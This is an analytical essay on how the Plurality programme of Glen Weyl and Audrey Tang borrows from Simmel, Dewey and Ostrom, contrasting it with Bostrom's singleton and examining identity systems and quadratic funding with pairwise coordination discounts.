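# Simmel, Dewey and Ostrom as sources for plural technology

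## The case for many institutions instead of one superintelligence

Some technologists and social scientists argue that the future of artificial intelligence lies in many overlapping institutions of people and machines, and that nobody should aim for a single system that works out what is best for everybody. They look for support mainly in three earlier social theorists. Georg Simmel described modern people as members of several groups at once. John Dewey thought of democracy as something citizens have to keep rebuilding around new problems. Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after fisheries, pastures and irrigation channels without handing them to the state or to private owners. Simmel and Dewey published these works before the electronic computer existed, and Ostrom became known for her research on natural resources. Later writers turned their ideas into claims about technology,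 and the ideas may have changed considerably in the process.

### One decision-maker at the top

The position that these writers oppose has a precise version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a looser one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the set-theory term for a set with one member to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

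Bostrom's singleton could take many forms. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine, if nothing else had the power to thwart the machine's plans. Bostrom even allowed for a singleton without a government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a self-enforcing moral code spread until everybody found it prudent to adopt it, he would count the arrangement as an "agency". All of these forms could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for space that burns up resources everyone might have used. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organization has grown from bands to city-states to nation states and alliances. He also acknowledged the danger that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization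 goes bad with it.

Bostrom writes that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect the people who decide its policy. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions that hardly anyone noticed, and might cultivate diversity inside its borders if that served its ends. So a world full of churches, firms, cities and AI agents could still be a singleton if some agency above them had final authority.

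In the looser version, one intelligence optimizes for everyone. It learns what people want, or what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly (AI theorists call this "coherent extrapolated volition"), computes the arrangement that serves those wants best, and puts it into effect. Such a machine might become a singleton, but neither idea implies the other. A world republic that governed by bargaining among its parties would be a singleton and would optimize nothing, while an AI planner that a single mid-sized country consulted about its budget would be an optimizer with no claim to supremacy. An objection to one therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the other.

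### Weyl's pluralism

Glen Weyl is an economist who works mainly on mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result. In *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), he defined pluralism as a social philosophy that fosters a diversity of social groups and cooperation between them. He reserved the capitalized word Plurality for technology that would serve this philosophy.

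Weyl's pluralism is both institutional and epistemic. Institutional pluralism rejects theories that recognize only isolated individuals or only the one big structure they live in. On this view, groups matter in their own right, and no group is central, not even the nation or humanity at large. Weyl points to existing arrangements of this kind. The American Electoral College gives weight to states as well as to population, Belgium balances its language communities, and Lebanon allots offices by religious confession. He also acknowledges that corporatism, a related approach that represents people by trade and industry, had its most ambitious trial under fascism, where the statistician Corrado Gini led the design of the scheme that replaced Mussolini's parliament.

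Epistemic pluralism is the view that no single rational logic can pick out the best social order. Weyl supports it with examples from religions, languages and academic fields. Economics and sociology start from contradictory premises, and scholars who try to bridge two fields usually create a third without replacing the original two, as happened when behavioural economics joined economics and psychology. He also doubts that anyone could state the problem of finding a perfect language, let alone solve it, because the best language depends on its setting. These examples are good evidence about languages and disciplines but weaker evidence against the technocrat, who doesn't need to unify all knowledge and claims only that some system could rank policies well enough to act on the ranking.

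To keep his distance from other pluralists Weyl adds three conditions. The set of groups must be free to evolve, which many conservatives would resist; groups must answer to their members, which fascist corporatism did not allow; and groups should seek common goals across their differences, which relativists tend to give up on. He then distils the whole into five principles, meant for institutions and for bodies of knowledge alike:

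1. Recognition: groups have a standing beyond the sum of their members.
2. Subsidiarity: a matter that mainly concerns one group goes to that group, while broader bodies deal largely with relations between groups.
3. Neutrality: widely acceptable rules govern dealings across groups and favour none of them.
4. Cooperation across diversity: support from a range of different groups counts for more than equally strong support from people who are alike.
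5. Adaptation: the list of recognized groups changes as society changes, and the system encourages new ones to form.

Weyl expects controversy over neutrality and adaptation, but most of his technical argument concerns the fourth principle, because an engineer can turn it into a formula. He defends it with seven formal models from statistics, voting theory, economics and computer security.

The statistical argument starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If many people each have an independent and equally reliable hint of the truth, a vote of all of them is more likely to be right than a vote of a few. But people's hints are not independent, since members of the same "tribe" tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard formula, when *n* people report with equally large errors, and the errors of any two of them correlate at *r*, their average is as accurate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)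 independent reports. With a hundred people and a correlation of 0.25, that is about four independent reports. Weyl concludes that a proposal backed by unconnected groups deserves more credence than its number of supporters alone would suggest.

A second model comes from Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 compared a bloc of votes with a crowd of single voters. If *M*² people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out and leave a typical margin of about *M*, so one delegate with *M* votes has as much influence as the whole crowd. Penrose inferred that a delegation's votes should grow with the square root of the population it represents. Weyl adds that real voters are neither perfectly independent nor a perfect bloc, so a fair rule would discount votes according to how closely the voters are tied. His security models apply the same reasoning to networks. An attack spreads easily through a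 cluster of connected machines, so a system that requires agreement among distant clusters is harder to capture.

The seven arguments are correlated, so together they support the conclusion less strongly than seven independent arguments would. Each starts from a familiar result that assumes people or machines are independent. Weyl relaxes that assumption, and breadth of support then counts for more. Each argument also requires information about who is close to whom. The jury argument holds only where the views people share are errors. If a group agrees because its members know something that outsiders don't, discounting their agreement discards that knowledge.

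Weyl himself raises several objections, including that an all-seeing record of everyone's relationships would be intrusive and that experts could design apparently neutral rules that favour people like themselves. He answers the first by saying that many such calculations can run in a decentralized or "at very least polycentric" way without much loss. For the second, he hopes that a small number of sturdy rules will perform well across several models, which would leave less room for manipulation. He presents both answers as research programmes, which they were in 2022.

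Weyl criticizes AI only near the end of the essay. He says the field's most prominent stated goal is one general intelligence that would rise above the diversity of intelligences and replace messy cooperation with optimization. Even the field's more modest work, in his view, favors machines that act alone and copy human abilities over machines that help people communicate. He finds the opposite fault in Web 3, the cluster of projects built on blockchains, which idealizes the individual free of all institutions. He objects to AI's aims rather than its techniques, and would happily use machine learning to help groups reach a rough consensus. His target is also the optimizer rather than Bostrom's singleton, which the essay does not mention. A singleton that was a federal world republic with plenty of internal disagreement might satisfy many of the five principles.

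### The Plurality book

Two years later, Weyl and Tang set out the programme in *Plurality* (2024), which they wrote with contributors working openly on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and released into the public domain. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, and the book draws heavily on Taiwan's experience with digital democracy. It proposes a middle course between technological libertarianism and centralized government by AI. A short opening chapter, *What is ⿻?* (⿻ is the book's symbol for its programme), divides the idea into a description of society (linked to Hannah Arendt), an ideal (linked to Danielle Allen) and a set of prescriptions (linked to Tang). The description presents society as made up of intersecting affiliations, rather than separate individuals or a single unified whole.

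*Plurality*'s *Living in a ⿻ World* defines the contrary view, which the book calls monist atomism, as the belief that universal laws acting on a basic set of atoms give the best understanding of the world. *Plurality*'s *Connected Society* applies this view to society, where individuals are the atoms and the nation state is the whole that connects them. Private property gives a thing one owner, official identity ties a person to a state, and one-person-one-vote treats citizens as interchangeable. The chapter acknowledges that such institutions won because they were simple and they scaled. A welfare office, for example, could hardly have paid pensions without one clear list of who was entitled to what.

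*Living in a ⿻ World* describes groups that overlap without nesting. By its figures, about 6 per cent of the world's Catholics live in the United States, and about 23 per cent of Americans are Catholic. Neither group contains the other, so no chart with individuals at the bottom and one whole at the top can show both.

Monist atomism is a label applied by opponents, and few people would use it for themselves. The book derives two visions of the future from it, a Libertarian one of sovereign individuals and a Technocratic one in which a unified AI planning system gives "unbiased" answers to any social problem. It concedes that both can look like caricatures. The label also doesn't match Bostrom's concept of a singleton. A world of two hundred sovereign nation states, each dealing directly with its own citizens, is monist and atomist by the book's account, yet it has no singleton. Anyone who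 wants to use the book's social theory against a single superintelligence therefore has to show that its objections to monist atomism also apply to a singleton.

### Simmel, Dewey and Ostrom

Georg Simmel was a German philosopher and one of the founders of sociology. Weyl and Tang take an account of personal identity as the product of many memberships from the study of intersecting social circles in his *Soziologie* (1908). Reinhard Bendix, who translated that study in 1955, titled it "The Web of Group-Affiliations" because he found the literal wording almost meaningless in English.

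The American philosopher John Dewey wrote about democracy throughout his career. Technologists use his book *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which came out of his exchange with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary citizens could govern a complex society. Dewey defined a public as the people affected so seriously by the indirect consequences of others' actions that someone needs to manage those consequences. Weyl and Tang draw on his claim that new technology keeps creating publics that existing institutions do not fit.

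Elinor Ostrom was an American political scientist who received the Nobel Prize in Economics in 2009. *Introduction to Volume 2*, the preface to a collection that includes her papers, traces her research from a 1965 dissertation on local governance through policing and natural resources to climate change and shared knowledge. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) disputed the belief that people who share a resource must ruin it unless the state or a private owner takes charge. Those who draw on her work use her eight design principles for lasting institutions that manage shared resources, and the idea of polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making centres adjust to one another under shared rules.

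The founding texts of Plurality explicitly acknowledge Simmel and Dewey as influences. A note to the 2022 essay includes them in an alphabetical list of eighteen influences, alongside Edmund Burke and two popes. The next note says that Weyl's thinking is in many ways closest to a progressive and pragmatist line that includes them both. Neither note cites a work by either man. The book *Plurality* makes fuller use of them. Its chapter *Connected Society* is built on the ideas of four thinkers, Henry George (the nineteenth-century advocate of a tax on land values), Simmel, Dewey and Norbert Wiener (the founder of cybernetics). Another chapter, *Social Markets*, cites Dewey as an authority on the side effects of innovation for people outside the transaction.

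The essay never names Ostrom. It offers "polycentrism" as an accurate but less accessible alternative to "pluralism", which hints at her influence, but a shared word is weak evidence of it. *Connected Society* does not mention her in its text or notes. She is also absent from the chapters on shared assets and the funding of public goods, where her work would be most relevant. *Plurality*'s *Property and Contract* discusses collective control of data, including data cooperatives, without citing her. A note in *Social Markets* observes that small groups outside state and market have long supplied goods that theory expects to be scarce, which is close to her subject, but it does not cite her either. These omissions don't prove that the authors ignored Ostrom or would disagree with her, but they do mean that her place in the argument for plural technology has to rest on other writers, especially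 those who want to govern populations of AI agents with rules like hers.

### Four questions for a borrowing

An idea may be perfectly sound and still be wrongly credited to Simmel or Dewey. What it loses then is the support of the older theory, with whatever evidence and argument stood behind it. Four questions help to decide how much of that support survives the move:

1. Did the thinker say it?
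2. Does the term keep its meaning?
3. Do the conditions of the original claim hold in the new use?
4. Do the thinker's other commitments resist that use?

Only the original text can settle whether a thinker made a particular claim, and translation can mislead even a careful reader. *Connected Society* suggests that a more literal translation of Simmel might have left us speaking of "intersecting global circles" instead of a world wide web, though it acknowledges that the influence is hard to trace. Simmel's translator, Bendix, chose the word "web", so claims that depend on that image cannot count as Simmel's view.

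The meaning of a term can also change with little notice. Pomona College's course notes, *Ostrom on Public Goods* (2024), explain polycentric governance as a search for alternatives between no regulation and outside coercion. That is a reasonable start for students, but it leaves out the many independent centres that give the idea its name, so a single village committee would fit the description. Ostrom's design principles have undergone similar changes. In *10 Design Principles for Governing the Commons*, the technologist Christopher Allen found her wording hard to follow and many of the adaptations he had seen no better.

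The third question matters most for empirical findings. Ostrom's evidence comes largely from people who depended on a resource for years and could see what their neighbours took from it. Software agents that an owner can copy or delete in a moment may meet neither condition. If so, her results could be used to form hypotheses about these agents but would not be evidence about them.

The fourth question concerns the rest of a thinker's work, including the parts a borrower would rather leave out. Weyl acknowledges, for example, that many writers in the tradition he claims focus on divisions that arise from historical injustice, whereas he wants formal rules, acceptable to nearly everyone, that determine which divisions should count. A writer who holds that the injustice is the reason to recognize a group at all may find a neutral formula the wrong instrument, however well it performs.

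## Simmel's intersecting circles and the Plurality book's account of identity

Simmel first discussed the crossing of social circles in "Über die Kreuzung sozialer Kreise" ("On the Crossing of Social Circles"), the fifth chapter of *Über soziale Differenzierung* (1890). He later expanded it into the sixth chapter of *Soziologie* (1908). Nicholas Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925) made the argument available in English. Spykman condensed the chapter and retold it in his own words, so his version is a good guide to the order of the argument but not to Simmel's vocabulary.

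### From inherited groups to chosen ones

Simmel begins by comparing how groups develop with how people connect ideas. As Spykman explains, the mind first links things that happen to turn up together, and only later notices that one feature recurs in many different settings. Similarly, people first belong with whoever lives around them, regardless of their own character. Later, people who have something in common find each other across the boundaries of family and village.

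In a village, a person's neighbours, kin and fellow worshippers were mostly the same people. Feudalism added another tie that people did not choose, obedience to a common lord. Free associations introduced choice, and Spykman stresses how little of a person's life they involve. A medieval guild regulated its members' whole lives, and an apprentice lived as one of his master's family. Members of a modern scientific society pay a subscription, perhaps contribute a paper, and are free to join anything else. Thrower's *The Web of Group-Affiliations*, a set of course notes on the later English translation, gives the Renaissance humanists as an early example, because a common interest in learning linked people born into separate groups.

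Simmel places a transitional form, concentric circles, between the old corporation and the modern association. Each circle lies wholly inside the next, as a trade lies inside a social class and the class inside a nation. Anyone in the smallest circle automatically belongs to the larger ones, so the extra memberships add no information about him. Learning that a chemist is also a Lutheran does add information, because those two circles cross and most members of each are outside the other. In Spykman's account, each new circle acts like a co-ordinate, fixing a person's place more exactly and making it less likely that anyone else shares it. Rank also distinguishes people, since someone who chairs one society, is a subordinate in a second and is a marginal member of a third is harder to match than someone with three ordinary memberships.

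Simmel describes two ways that new circles arise. Some bring together people from many narrower groups. Metalworkers and metal manufacturers once thought of themselves as one trade, but wage-earners became a class when it stopped mattering whether they made guns or toys, and their employers later combined in the same way. The women's movement is another example. The home had tied each woman to a few people, and industry loosened that tie by drawing working-class women into factories and taking over much of middle-class women's housework. Working-class women hoped to return to the home and middle-class women hoped to get out of it, but both could now act together as women on matters such as property and the guardianship of children. Other circles form when an all-embracing group splits, as when people stopped finding their work, friends and politics in a single guild.

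Simmel also describes how the Catholic clergy crosses all other social circles without making its members distinct. It draws priests from every class, but each priest gives up his former ties, and celibacy keeps him from forming the most binding new one. A group whose members come from every part of society may therefore consist of people who each have only one loyalty, which a measure of diversity based on members' origins would miss.

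### The arithmetic of a city

Simmel did not attach numbers to his co-ordinates, but a simple example shows how quickly adding circles reduces the number of people who share the same memberships. Suppose a city has one million people and ten circles, each containing half the residents, and that membership of one circle does not predict membership of another. Ten circles allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different combinations of membership, so on average about 977 people share each one. Twenty circles allow 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, which is roughly one person per combination.

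Even with an average of one resident per profile, many residents share a profile. If residents fall into the profiles at random, some profiles are empty while others hold two or three people, and only about 39 per cent of residents have a profile to themselves. With thirty circles, fewer than a thousand residents share a profile. Fewer circles are needed if rank within each circle also counts. If each of ten circles divides residents equally into outsiders, ordinary members and officers, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, profiles, with an average of about 17 people in each.

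Few real clubs enrol half a city. If each of the twenty circles contains only 5 per cent of the residents, about 358,000 people belong to none of them and therefore have identical profiles. Small circles sharply distinguish only their members.

Correlation between memberships has a larger effect on how many people share a profile. If the twenty circles are concentric, only 21 profiles are possible, because a person's innermost circle determines all the others. If people are spread evenly across those profiles, about 47,600 share each one. If the circles instead come in four bundles of five, and people who join one circle in a bundle always join the other four, there are 16 possible profiles, each shared by 62,500 people under the same even spread.

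Partial overlap has a milder effect. Suppose half the city belongs to the first of the twenty circles, and each resident's answer for every later circle matches their answer for the previous one nine times out of ten. All 1.05 million profiles remain possible, but about 67,500 people belong to every circle and another 67,500 to none. Entropy, the standard measure of information, expresses how much an answer reveals as an equivalent number of evenly split yes-or-no questions. By this measure, the twenty memberships distinguish people about as well as ten independent ones.

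Dutch society before the 1960s was close to the bundled case. A Catholic was likely to have a Catholic school, trade union, newspaper and broadcaster, and Calvinists had their own. Such a society has many associations but comparatively little crossing between them. Simmel's argument depends on that crossing, so the number of associations does not show how far the argument applies.

### Simmel in *Plurality*

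*Plurality* introduces Simmel after a short history of identity papers. People who rarely left their village needed none. Monasteries, universities and guilds then began issuing marks of membership, and baptismal registers helped to establish the birth certificate, on which most other papers now depend. Clinics and children's football teams came to rely on the state to vouch for people's identity. The United States achieved universal birth registration only in 1940. Weyl and Tang acknowledge that state papers freed people to travel and deal with strangers, but object that the papers describe people almost entirely through their relationship with the state.

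Weyl and Tang take the alternative from Simmel. In a simple society, kin supply most of a person's identity. In a city, people work, worship, and support political causes or sports teams with different circles, so hardly anybody else has the same combination. People have less in common with those around them, and feel unique or misunderstood, depending on their mood. So far this is a fair summary of Simmel's chapter. Weyl and Tang conclude that the individual whom state identity systems try to free from communities is a product of many communities, and that identity systems fit for modern life "would need to mirror" that structure.

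The Plurality book's chapter on identity uses the spelling "(in)dividual" because it reads Simmel as saying that a person becomes an individual by being divided among loyalties, and so "dividual". The chapter cites no passage in which Simmel uses that word, and Spykman's version puts more emphasis on the person's unity. Divergent loyalties may threaten to split a person only because he is a unity, and meeting them makes him more conscious of being one. "Dividual" has a separate history. The anthropologists McKim Marriott and Marilyn Strathern used it for persons made up of their relations with others, in South Asia and Melanesia respectively. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze used it in 1990 for people whom computerized systems of control break up into data and passwords, which makes his usage an awkward precedent for a chapter about identity systems.

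The book calls Simmel's theory "intersectional", a word that needs similar care. Most readers will connect it with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced "intersectionality" in 1989 to explain how Black women could suffer discrimination that courts missed when they considered race and sex separately. Simmel's circles intersect whether or not anyone is wronged, so his theory and Crenshaw's argument about injustice don't support each other.

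The book also places Simmel between two other founders of sociology. In its account, Max Weber represents the individualist view of society and deeply influenced libertarianism, while Émile Durkheim represents the collectivist view and deeply influenced technocracy. Both then look like simplified versions of Simmel's richer view. This scheme is useful for teaching but shaky as history, and the chapter offers no source for it. Weber's individualism was a rule for explaining social events through what people do and mean, and it does not imply support for a small state. A few pages earlier, the same chapter credits him with canonizing the rational modern state, which fits poorly with linking him to libertarianism. Durkheim wanted occupational groups to stand between the citizen and the government, and could fairly be called a pluralist himself.

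Coser (1977), in *The Significance of Simmel's Work*, instead presents Simmel's sociology as a rejection of Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer, who compared society to an organism, and of the German historians' habit of describing unique events. The three founders were also less opposed than the diagram suggests. According to Frisby's *Georg Simmel*, Durkheim criticized Simmel's conception of sociology but respected his work. Boy (2020), in *'The metropolis and the life of spirit' by Georg Simmel*, notes that Weber and Simmel both associated cities with individual freedom and wider choice.

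Weyl and Tang go further and suggest that Simmel's theory helps to explain why scholars of complex cities, such as economists, base their explanations on individuals, while scholars of simple societies base theirs on groups. The Chicago sociologists, who specialised in the city, are an obvious difficulty for this suggestion. Boy describes them as the main channel through which Simmel reached American sociology. At first they took from him his analysis of interaction and conflict.

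### Circles and webs

*Plurality* credits Simmel, in the introduction to the same chapter, with originating the idea of the "web" as a critique of the individualist concept of identity. It corrects this a few pages later, where it attributes the word to Bendix and calls it a mistranslation. Bendix's translation appeared in one volume with Simmel's *Conflict*. Thirty years earlier, Spykman had used the literal wording, "The Intersection of Social Circles", as a heading.

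Little evidence supports the book's speculation that Bendix's choice may have inspired the name of the World Wide Web. The book's note cites a 2021 review by Miloš Broćić and Daniel Silver, *The Influence of Simmel on American Sociology since 1975*. As its title indicates, the review is about sociologists, but the Web was named at a physics laboratory. The Web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, recalled in his memoir *Weaving the Web* (1999) that he took the word from mathematics, where it can mean a collection of points in which any point may link to any other. Weyl and Tang's argument does not depend on the story.

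The choice between circles and webs also matters because a web consists of lines between people, while a circle is a group with people in it. The sociologist Ronald Breiger worked out how the two are related in *The Duality of Persons and Groups* (1974), which treats people as linked by the groups they share and groups as linked by the members they share. His method starts with a table *A* that has a row for each person and a column for each group, with 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Multiplying *A* by its transpose *A*ᵀ (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) gives a table of people against people, where each entry is the number of groups that two people share. Multiplying in the other order, *A*ᵀ*A*, gives a table of groups against groups, where each entry is the number of members that two groups share.

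Reducing circles to a web of connections between people loses information. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara all sing in one choir. Each pair shares one group, so the web is a triangle. Now suppose instead that Anna and Ben share a chess club, Ben and Clara a trade union, and Clara and Anna a parish. The web is the same triangle, but each person is now at the intersection of two groups, and no group contains all three. An identity system that recorded only who is connected to whom would lose this difference, which is the subject of Simmel's theory. So would voting and funding formulas that try to discount the support of people who are alike, if they relied only on those connections.

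Network researchers have nonetheless followed Simmel's chapter on group affiliations most faithfully. Talcott Parsons, who did much to establish the sociological canon, reportedly wrote a chapter on Simmel for *The Structure of Social Action* but removed it, and Boy describes American readers as absorbing Simmel piece by piece afterwards. *Georg Simmel's Contribution to Social Network Research*, a commentary published in 2021, argues that his work was more influential and more systematic than scholars usually allow, and traces one line of that influence to the chapter on group affiliations. *Plurality* therefore has scholarly support for reading Simmel as a theorist of structure, but less for its claim that he was a critic of individualism.

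### Two kinds of individualism

In *Grundfragen der Soziologie*, Simmel (1917) distinguished two ideals of the individual. The eighteenth-century ideal, which he called quantitative individualism, was to free people from church, state and guild so that the human nature common to everyone could develop. It treated each person as one among equals. The nineteenth-century ideal, qualitative individualism, was linked to the division of labour and added that each person should be particular and irreplaceable.

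*Plurality* uses this distinction quite well. One-person-one-vote and the national identity number belong to the first ideal, and the person at a unique crossing of circles belongs to the second. But a unique position is only part of what Simmel meant by qualitative individuality. Two residents may have different profiles because one of them once joined a tennis club, which is not a difference of character. Thrower also records that memberships shape a person's personality, which in turn influences the memberships they choose.

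Simmel cared intensely about individuality and did not seek to diminish it by explaining it. *Georg Simmel's political thought* (Moebius, 2021) describes his position before 1914 as a "liberal-Nietzschean aristocratic individualism". Weyl, by contrast, wants groups to answer to their members "without putting those individuals above the groups in fundamental significance". Simmel could agree with Weyl that individuals owe their distinctness to groups and still hold that the individuals are what matters. The Plurality book conflates an explanation of the individual with a criticism of individualism, and Simmel supplied only the explanation.

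Simmel also thought that the more distinctive a group is, the less individual its members tend to be. In Spykman's summary of a related argument, people keep a roughly fixed proportion between the social and individual sides of their lives. A small group has a marked character and gives its members little room to differ, while a large one gives them more. Under the first of Weyl's five principles, institutions should recognize groups as something more than their members. If Simmel was right, a small group that grows more distinctive with recognition may leave its members less room to differ.

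In Spykman's account, the modern state limited its regulation of private life to what was needed to protect the whole, and voluntary associations filled the space it left. These associations did not need force, because members who disliked the rules could leave and those who stayed cared what the others thought. On this account, the impersonal citizenship that *Plurality* treats as an abstraction from social life helps people belong to intersecting circles. A craftsman with a passport can leave his guild more easily than one who has only the guild to vouch for him.

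### Divided loyalties and the calculating city

Plurality's account of the person among many circles is mostly cheerful, apart from the remark about feeling misunderstood. Simmel's is more anxious. He thought that belonging to one group gives a person certainty, while belonging to several brings wavering and conflict, both within the person and with others. One of his examples was marriage, which attaches each spouse to a second family. He thought such conflicts could strengthen a personality, but he treated disruption as a real danger. An identity system can list a person's union and employer together, but the person still has to choose between them on the day of a strike.

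A stronger resistance comes from a lecture Simmel gave in Dresden in 1903, ahead of an exhibition where German cities compared their methods of administration. English readers know it as "The Metropolis and Mental Life", though Boy prefers "the life of spirit" because earlier translators had turned Simmel's philosophical terms into psychological ones. Beneath the social philosophies of his age, Simmel finds the subject's resistance to "being levelled and consumed within a social-technological mechanism". The city provokes this resistance by bombarding people with impressions, and they protect themselves by reacting with the intellect, the least sensitive part of the mind. The intellect deals with people as money deals with goods, ignoring whatever is peculiar to them, so that suppliers and customers become items in a calculation.

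Simmel connected this habit with everything that makes a big city run. He observed that if all the clocks in Berlin went wrong by even an hour, the city's economic life would be in disarray for a long time. Metropolitan life therefore requires punctuality and exactness, which crowd out people's instinctive and self-directed traits. He also noted a wish to turn the whole world into an arithmetic problem. An identity system that encodes a person's affiliations so that institutions can compute with them looks like a further step in the same direction. Unlike money, which records one quantity, it records many qualities, but each one still has to become an entry that a stranger's machine can read.

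In 1911 Simmel generalized the worry in an essay on what he called the tragedy of culture. People become cultivated by making things outside themselves, such as laws, tools, sciences and works of art, and then absorbing them. Once made, these things develop by a logic of their own. Scholars, for example, keep refining a technique after the refinements have stopped helping anyone understand anything. Cultural products also accumulate without limit, and people end up surrounded by more of them than they can absorb in a lifetime, yet cannot simply reject them. Simmel called this a tragedy because the damage comes from the same creative activity that makes culture possible. He regarded the fetishism that Karl Marx had found in commodities as a special case of it.

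The same idea could apply to identity systems. A nurse might first use a credential because it is a convenient way to prove her training in another town. Employers might then come to expect it, and later several others, until she spends her evenings maintaining a record that was supposed to represent her. Each added requirement would be reasonable on its own. A system that records people's affiliations more fully leaves more room for these demands to grow than a birth certificate does.

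### What the borrowers can reply

Simmel described the crossing of circles but did not propose it as a programme. He ended the German text of his Dresden lecture, *Die Großstädte und das Geistesleben*, by saying that the task was only to understand the forces he had described, not to accuse or pardon them. A true description of modern life is not by itself a reason to build identity systems that resemble it, since modern life also includes things nobody wants to reproduce, such as loneliness.

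Weyl and Tang can fill this gap by adding the premise that individuality is worth having. If crossing circles help to produce it, there is then a reason to protect the conditions under which circles cross. Simmel would have accepted the premise, and the claim about crossing circles is his own theory. He supported that theory with historical examples but did not test it systematically, so it is a respectable hypothesis about institutions rather than a finding. His account makes the conditions fairly clear. People must be free to join and leave associations, and no association or other circle may claim the whole person.

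Mirroring is not on that list, and in one respect it works against what is on it. The memberships that together make a person unique also let anyone who can read the full profile identify that person. Twenty independent memberships, each held by half the population, come close to picking out one resident of a city of a million, and thirty-three would be enough to give everyone on Earth a separate profile. Weyl and Tang could draw here on Simmel's work on secret societies, which they cite for the claim that shared secrets help a new group to form. Such a group would not survive a system that showed every member's affiliations to anyone who asked.

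A better way to borrow from Simmel is to start from the idea that a modern association claims only part of each member's life. A library needs proof that a reader lives in the town, but it doesn't need details of her union or parish. An identity system based on this idea would let her prove one membership without revealing the others, which existing cryptographic credentials can do. Different circles could vouch for different things, so a refugee without a birth certificate might still establish her identity through a school, an employer and a congregation. State papers would still be available to people who want to leave all three.

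This version also holds up reasonably well against Simmel's more pessimistic idea, the tragedy of culture. That idea applies to state registers as much as to anything meant to replace them, so it is no reason to prefer one over the other. It does support using systems that collect little data and delete it quickly. A membership that stays on the record after its holder has left the circle is a small instance of what Simmel feared, and the remedy is to let her delete it.

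## Simmel's circles turned into rules for voting, funding and social media

Weyl and several co-authors propose rules under which a vote, a donation or a "like" has more effect when it comes from outside the circles that already support something. This goes further than letting people prove their memberships, which need not change how much anyone's opinion counts. The rules build on an earlier funding formula that ignores circles.

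### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

A park or a free piece of software benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so most of them pay too little. Majority voting can make everyone contribute, but it gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. In 2012 Weyl proposed quadratic voting, in which people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people buy votes on each issue roughly in proportion to how much they care about it.

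Quadratic voting needs a fixed list of issues. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, adapted it to projects that anyone can propose at any time. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs shared programs, and Zoë Hitzig was then at Harvard. If person *i* gives *c*ᵢ, the project receives

*F* = (Σ√*c*ᵢ)²

and a sponsor makes up the difference between *F* and the gifts. Four people who give 1 token each raise (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16 tokens, 12 of them from the sponsor. One person who gives 4 tokens raises only 4.

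The roots and the square correct exactly for free riding. In ordinary fundraising, a selfish giver stops when another token of funding is worth just one token to her. If a thousand people benefit equally, that token is worth a thousand tokens to them together, so the project is far too small. Under the quadratic rule, a small extra gift from person *i* raises *F* by Σ√*c*ⱼ / √*c*ᵢ times the gift, so she stops when another token of funding is worth √*c*ᵢ / Σ√*c*ⱼ to her. These fractions add up to 1 across all the givers, so the last token of funding is worth one token to them together, which is what it costs. In the example, the rule multiplies each person's extra pennies by four, so each of the four givers stops when another token of funding is worth a quarter of a token to her.

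The proof assumes that people are selfish, that the sponsor can tell them apart, that money was fairly distributed to begin with, and that givers ignore the cost of the match. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if taxes pay for the match and givers take this into account, funding can stop when one more token would still bring about two tokens' worth of benefit. A sponsor with a limited budget can blend the rule with ordinary giving, so that *F* = α(Σ√*c*ᵢ)² + (1 − α)Σ*c*ᵢ. With α at one half, the four givers raise 10 tokens and the sponsor pays 6. Existing schemes match donations less systematically. New York City, for example, matched small campaign donations six to one, up to $175.

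### A term for each pair of givers

Multiplying out the square separates the gifts from the match:

(Σ√*c*ᵢ)² = Σ*c*ᵢ + Σ 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ), where the last sum has one term for every pair of givers.

Four people form six pairs. If each person gives 1 token, each pair term is worth 2 tokens, so the project receives 4 tokens in gifts and 12 from the pair terms.

Each pair term rewards two people for supporting something that benefits them both, which is wasteful if they would have done so anyway. Two siblings who pool their money and split their gifts equally get two tokens of funding for every token they spend, so they keep giving until another token of funding is worth only half a token to them. Fraud can cost the sponsor far more. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin (2019) pointed out that two people can each pay a large sum into their own sham project and collect a match equal to everything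 they put in. If the sponsor's matching fund is fixed, they can take nearly all of it by paying in enough.

One remedy is to cancel the pair terms between people who already cooperate. If all four givers belong to one circle, all six terms disappear and the project receives 4 tokens. If they form two circles of two, only the two terms within those circles disappear, and the project receives 4 + 8 = 12 tokens.

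Buterin's own rule reduces the pair terms gradually and needs no list of circles. For each pair of givers, it adds up √(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) over all the projects in the funding round to get a total *T*. It then multiplies the pair's terms by *M* / (*M* + *T*), where the sponsor sets *M*. A pair keeps nearly all of its match if the two people seldom fund the same projects, and loses most of it if they always do. No pair can collect more than 2*M* in total.

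When there is only one project and everyone gives 1 token, *T* is 1 for every pair. With *M* at 10, the project receives about 14.9 tokens whatever circles the givers belong to. The rule distinguishes between pairs only by what else they fund. If each person has also given 1 token to each of nine other projects that only their circle of two funds, *T* is 10 within each circle. The discount then halves the pair terms within circles, and the original project receives about 13.3 tokens. If all four people have given 1 token to each of the ten projects, the original project receives 10 tokens.

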